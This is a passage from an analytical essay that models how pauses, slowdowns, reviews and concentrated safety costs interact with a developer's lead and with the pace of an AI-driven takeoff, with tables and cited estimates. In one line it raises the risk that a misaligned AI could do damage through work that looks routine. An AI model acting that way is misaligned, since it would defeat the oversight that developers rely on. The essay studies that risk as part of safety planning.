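| No safety cost | 14.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| One-month pause before the range | 14.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| One-month pause within the range | 15.1 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 20% loss of speed | 17.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Two reviews within the range | 15.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

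A pause before the range delays its start but gives developers and governments no extra time with the systems in it. The pause may still be useful if either spends the month preparing.

At r = 3, a pause within the dangerous range nearly triples the time AI spends there, whereas the slowdown adds only four days. But the developer has to recognise the range during the 17 days AI takes to pass through it. A pause scheduled for the start of the fourth month would come too late, because the twentieth doubling ends after 2.7 months. If nobody knows where the dangerous range lies, a standing cost or a review at regular capability intervals has the advantage of covering every range.

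### The lead over a rival

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader but is L months behind. The ratio of their software levels is

A(t) / A(t − L)

If software grows exponentially at rate g, this ratio is constant at e^(gL). If r is above 1, growth speeds up, so L months contain more doublings over time and the ratio grows. If r is below 1, the ratio shrinks. The next table shows the ratio for a one-month lead.

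| r | Leader's advantage when the rival starts | Leader's advantage at its twentieth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1.0 | 6.3-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 1.2 | 6.7-fold | 28-fold |
| 3 | 8.3-fold | 12,000-fold |

The rival is exactly one month behind in every row. Ord warns that the widening gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power.

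Current leads are short. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That lag equals 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If software progress were eight times as fast and compute stayed fixed, overall AI progress would be four times as fast, and a four-month lag would equal about 32 points.

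Individual models rarely stay ahead for long either. Epoch AI also found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. A company can lead for longer than any one of its models if its own next model takes the lead.

A developer that slows down alone spends its lead. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead" and points out that it buys only as much time as the lead is long. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes there for himself.) A lead of L months pays for one pause of L months, or for L/d reviews of length d. For a proportional cost, the leader stays ahead until a milestone T months away if

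T(1/m − 1) ≤ L, which means m ≥ T/(T + L)

With a four-month lead and the twentieth doubling as the milestone, the leader can afford the following:

| r | Largest slowdown that keeps the leader ahead | Share of cognitive labour, if it takes only labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17% | 46% |
| 1.2 | 42% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 95% |

With stronger feedback, a given lead can offset a larger proportional safety cost because the explosion is over sooner. At r = 3, without a safety cost, the leader would finish all twenty doublings before the rival's AI-driven phase began. But if the leader takes on the largest cost its lead can offset, it has no lead left at the milestone. The calculation also assumes that the rival neither copies the leader's methods nor steals its models.

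The same lead can also disappear quickly when measured in capability. At r = 3, a leader with a one-month lead that pauses for a month at its twentieth doubling goes from a 12,000-fold advantage to none.

If a rule applies to every developer, the result depends on how it takes effect. A pause on the same dates leaves the ratio between leader and rival unchanged. A pause at the same capability level lets the rival catch up while the leader waits, but the leader regains its advantage when the rival has to pause. A shared proportional cost leaves the ratio unchanged at each level of the leader's software, but lengthens the rival's lag in months.

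A standing cost that only one developer pays also puts that developer at a commercial disadvantage, because competitors can offer the same work for less. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes limiting this cost by using expensive, specialised agents only for the less than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk.

Using safer agents only for dangerous tasks could greatly reduce the delay. Suppose they need twenty times as much compute for each task. If they did all the AI labour, research would be 59 per cent slower at p = 0.3, and the twenty doublings would take eight months longer at r = 1.2, which is more than a four-month lead would allow. If they did 1 per cent of the tasks, research would be 5 per cent slower and the delay would be nine days. But it is hard to know in advance which tasks are dangerous, particularly if a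 misaligned AI could do its damage through work that looks routine.

### What the time buys

A delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the extra time. In an AI-driven takeoff, most of the labour for safety research would also come from AI, so how much research can be done in a month depends on when in the takeoff that month falls. After ten doublings, a developer has about a thousand times as much AI labour as at the start, and after twenty, about a million times.

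A developer that permanently gives a fifth of its labour to safety delays the twentieth doubling by about 12 days when p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. The table compares this with pauses of the same length, during which all the labour goes to safety. One unit in the table is a month's work by the labour available at the start.

| Measure | Safety work by the tenth doubling | Safety work by the twentieth | The same, if crowding reduces the value of extra labour |
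|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at the start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pause after the tenth doubling | 390 | 390 | 3 |
| Pause after the twentieth doubling | 0 | 400,000 | 24 |
| A fifth of labour throughout | 90 | 65,000 | 45 |

The last pause provides six times as much safety labour as the standing share, but all of it comes after AI has gone through its first twenty doublings with no safety work. A developer that expects serious danger at the twelfth doubling would do better with the standing share or the earlier pause.

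The last column assumes that safety research suffers from crowding as much as capabilities research does, so that doubling the labour speeds it up by only 23 per cent. A million times as much labour then makes safety research 64 times as fast, and the standing share achieves nearly twice as much as the late pause. The choice between them therefore depends on how well safety research can use a huge number of AI researchers at once, which nobody has measured. (These figures count only labour. A pause would also free all the experiment compute, which helps the case for pausing.)

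A late pause also lets researchers examine the system that worries them instead of guessing from a weaker one. They may learn a great deal in the first few weeks and less later, which favours a short pause at the right moment. But they would rely on more capable AI systems to do the safety work, and those systems have to be trustworthy enough for it. Earlier safety work could help establish whether they are.

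The choice also depends on the kind of safety problem. In *Safety Tax Functions*, Cotton-Barratt distinguishes problems that people solve once from problems that require more work at every new level of capability. A single well-timed pause suits the first kind, and a standing share suits the second. A major problem might also need a little upkeep after it is solved, in which case a developer would want a pause followed by a small standing share.

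Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine one pause that solves alignment, after which the race resumes as before. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to meet the standard and move on. This resembles the repeated reviews more than the single pause or the constant slowdown. He also gives a reason to pause earlier rather than later. Advanced AI may worsen other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so waiting becomes riskier as capabilities rise.

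To be worthwhile, a delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI enough to outweigh the risks people face while waiting. Carlsmith estimates the average person's risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent. He argues that even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

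Safety work may not speed up as capabilities work does. The parts that need human judgement or weeks of observation are limited by elapsed time. For these, a standing team has all 5.9 months of the slowed takeoff, while work done only during the pause has 12 days. At r = 3, even the standing team has less than three months, with only 18 days between the tenth doubling and the twentieth. A task that takes people six weeks would fit between those doublings only if the developer stopped research during that period.
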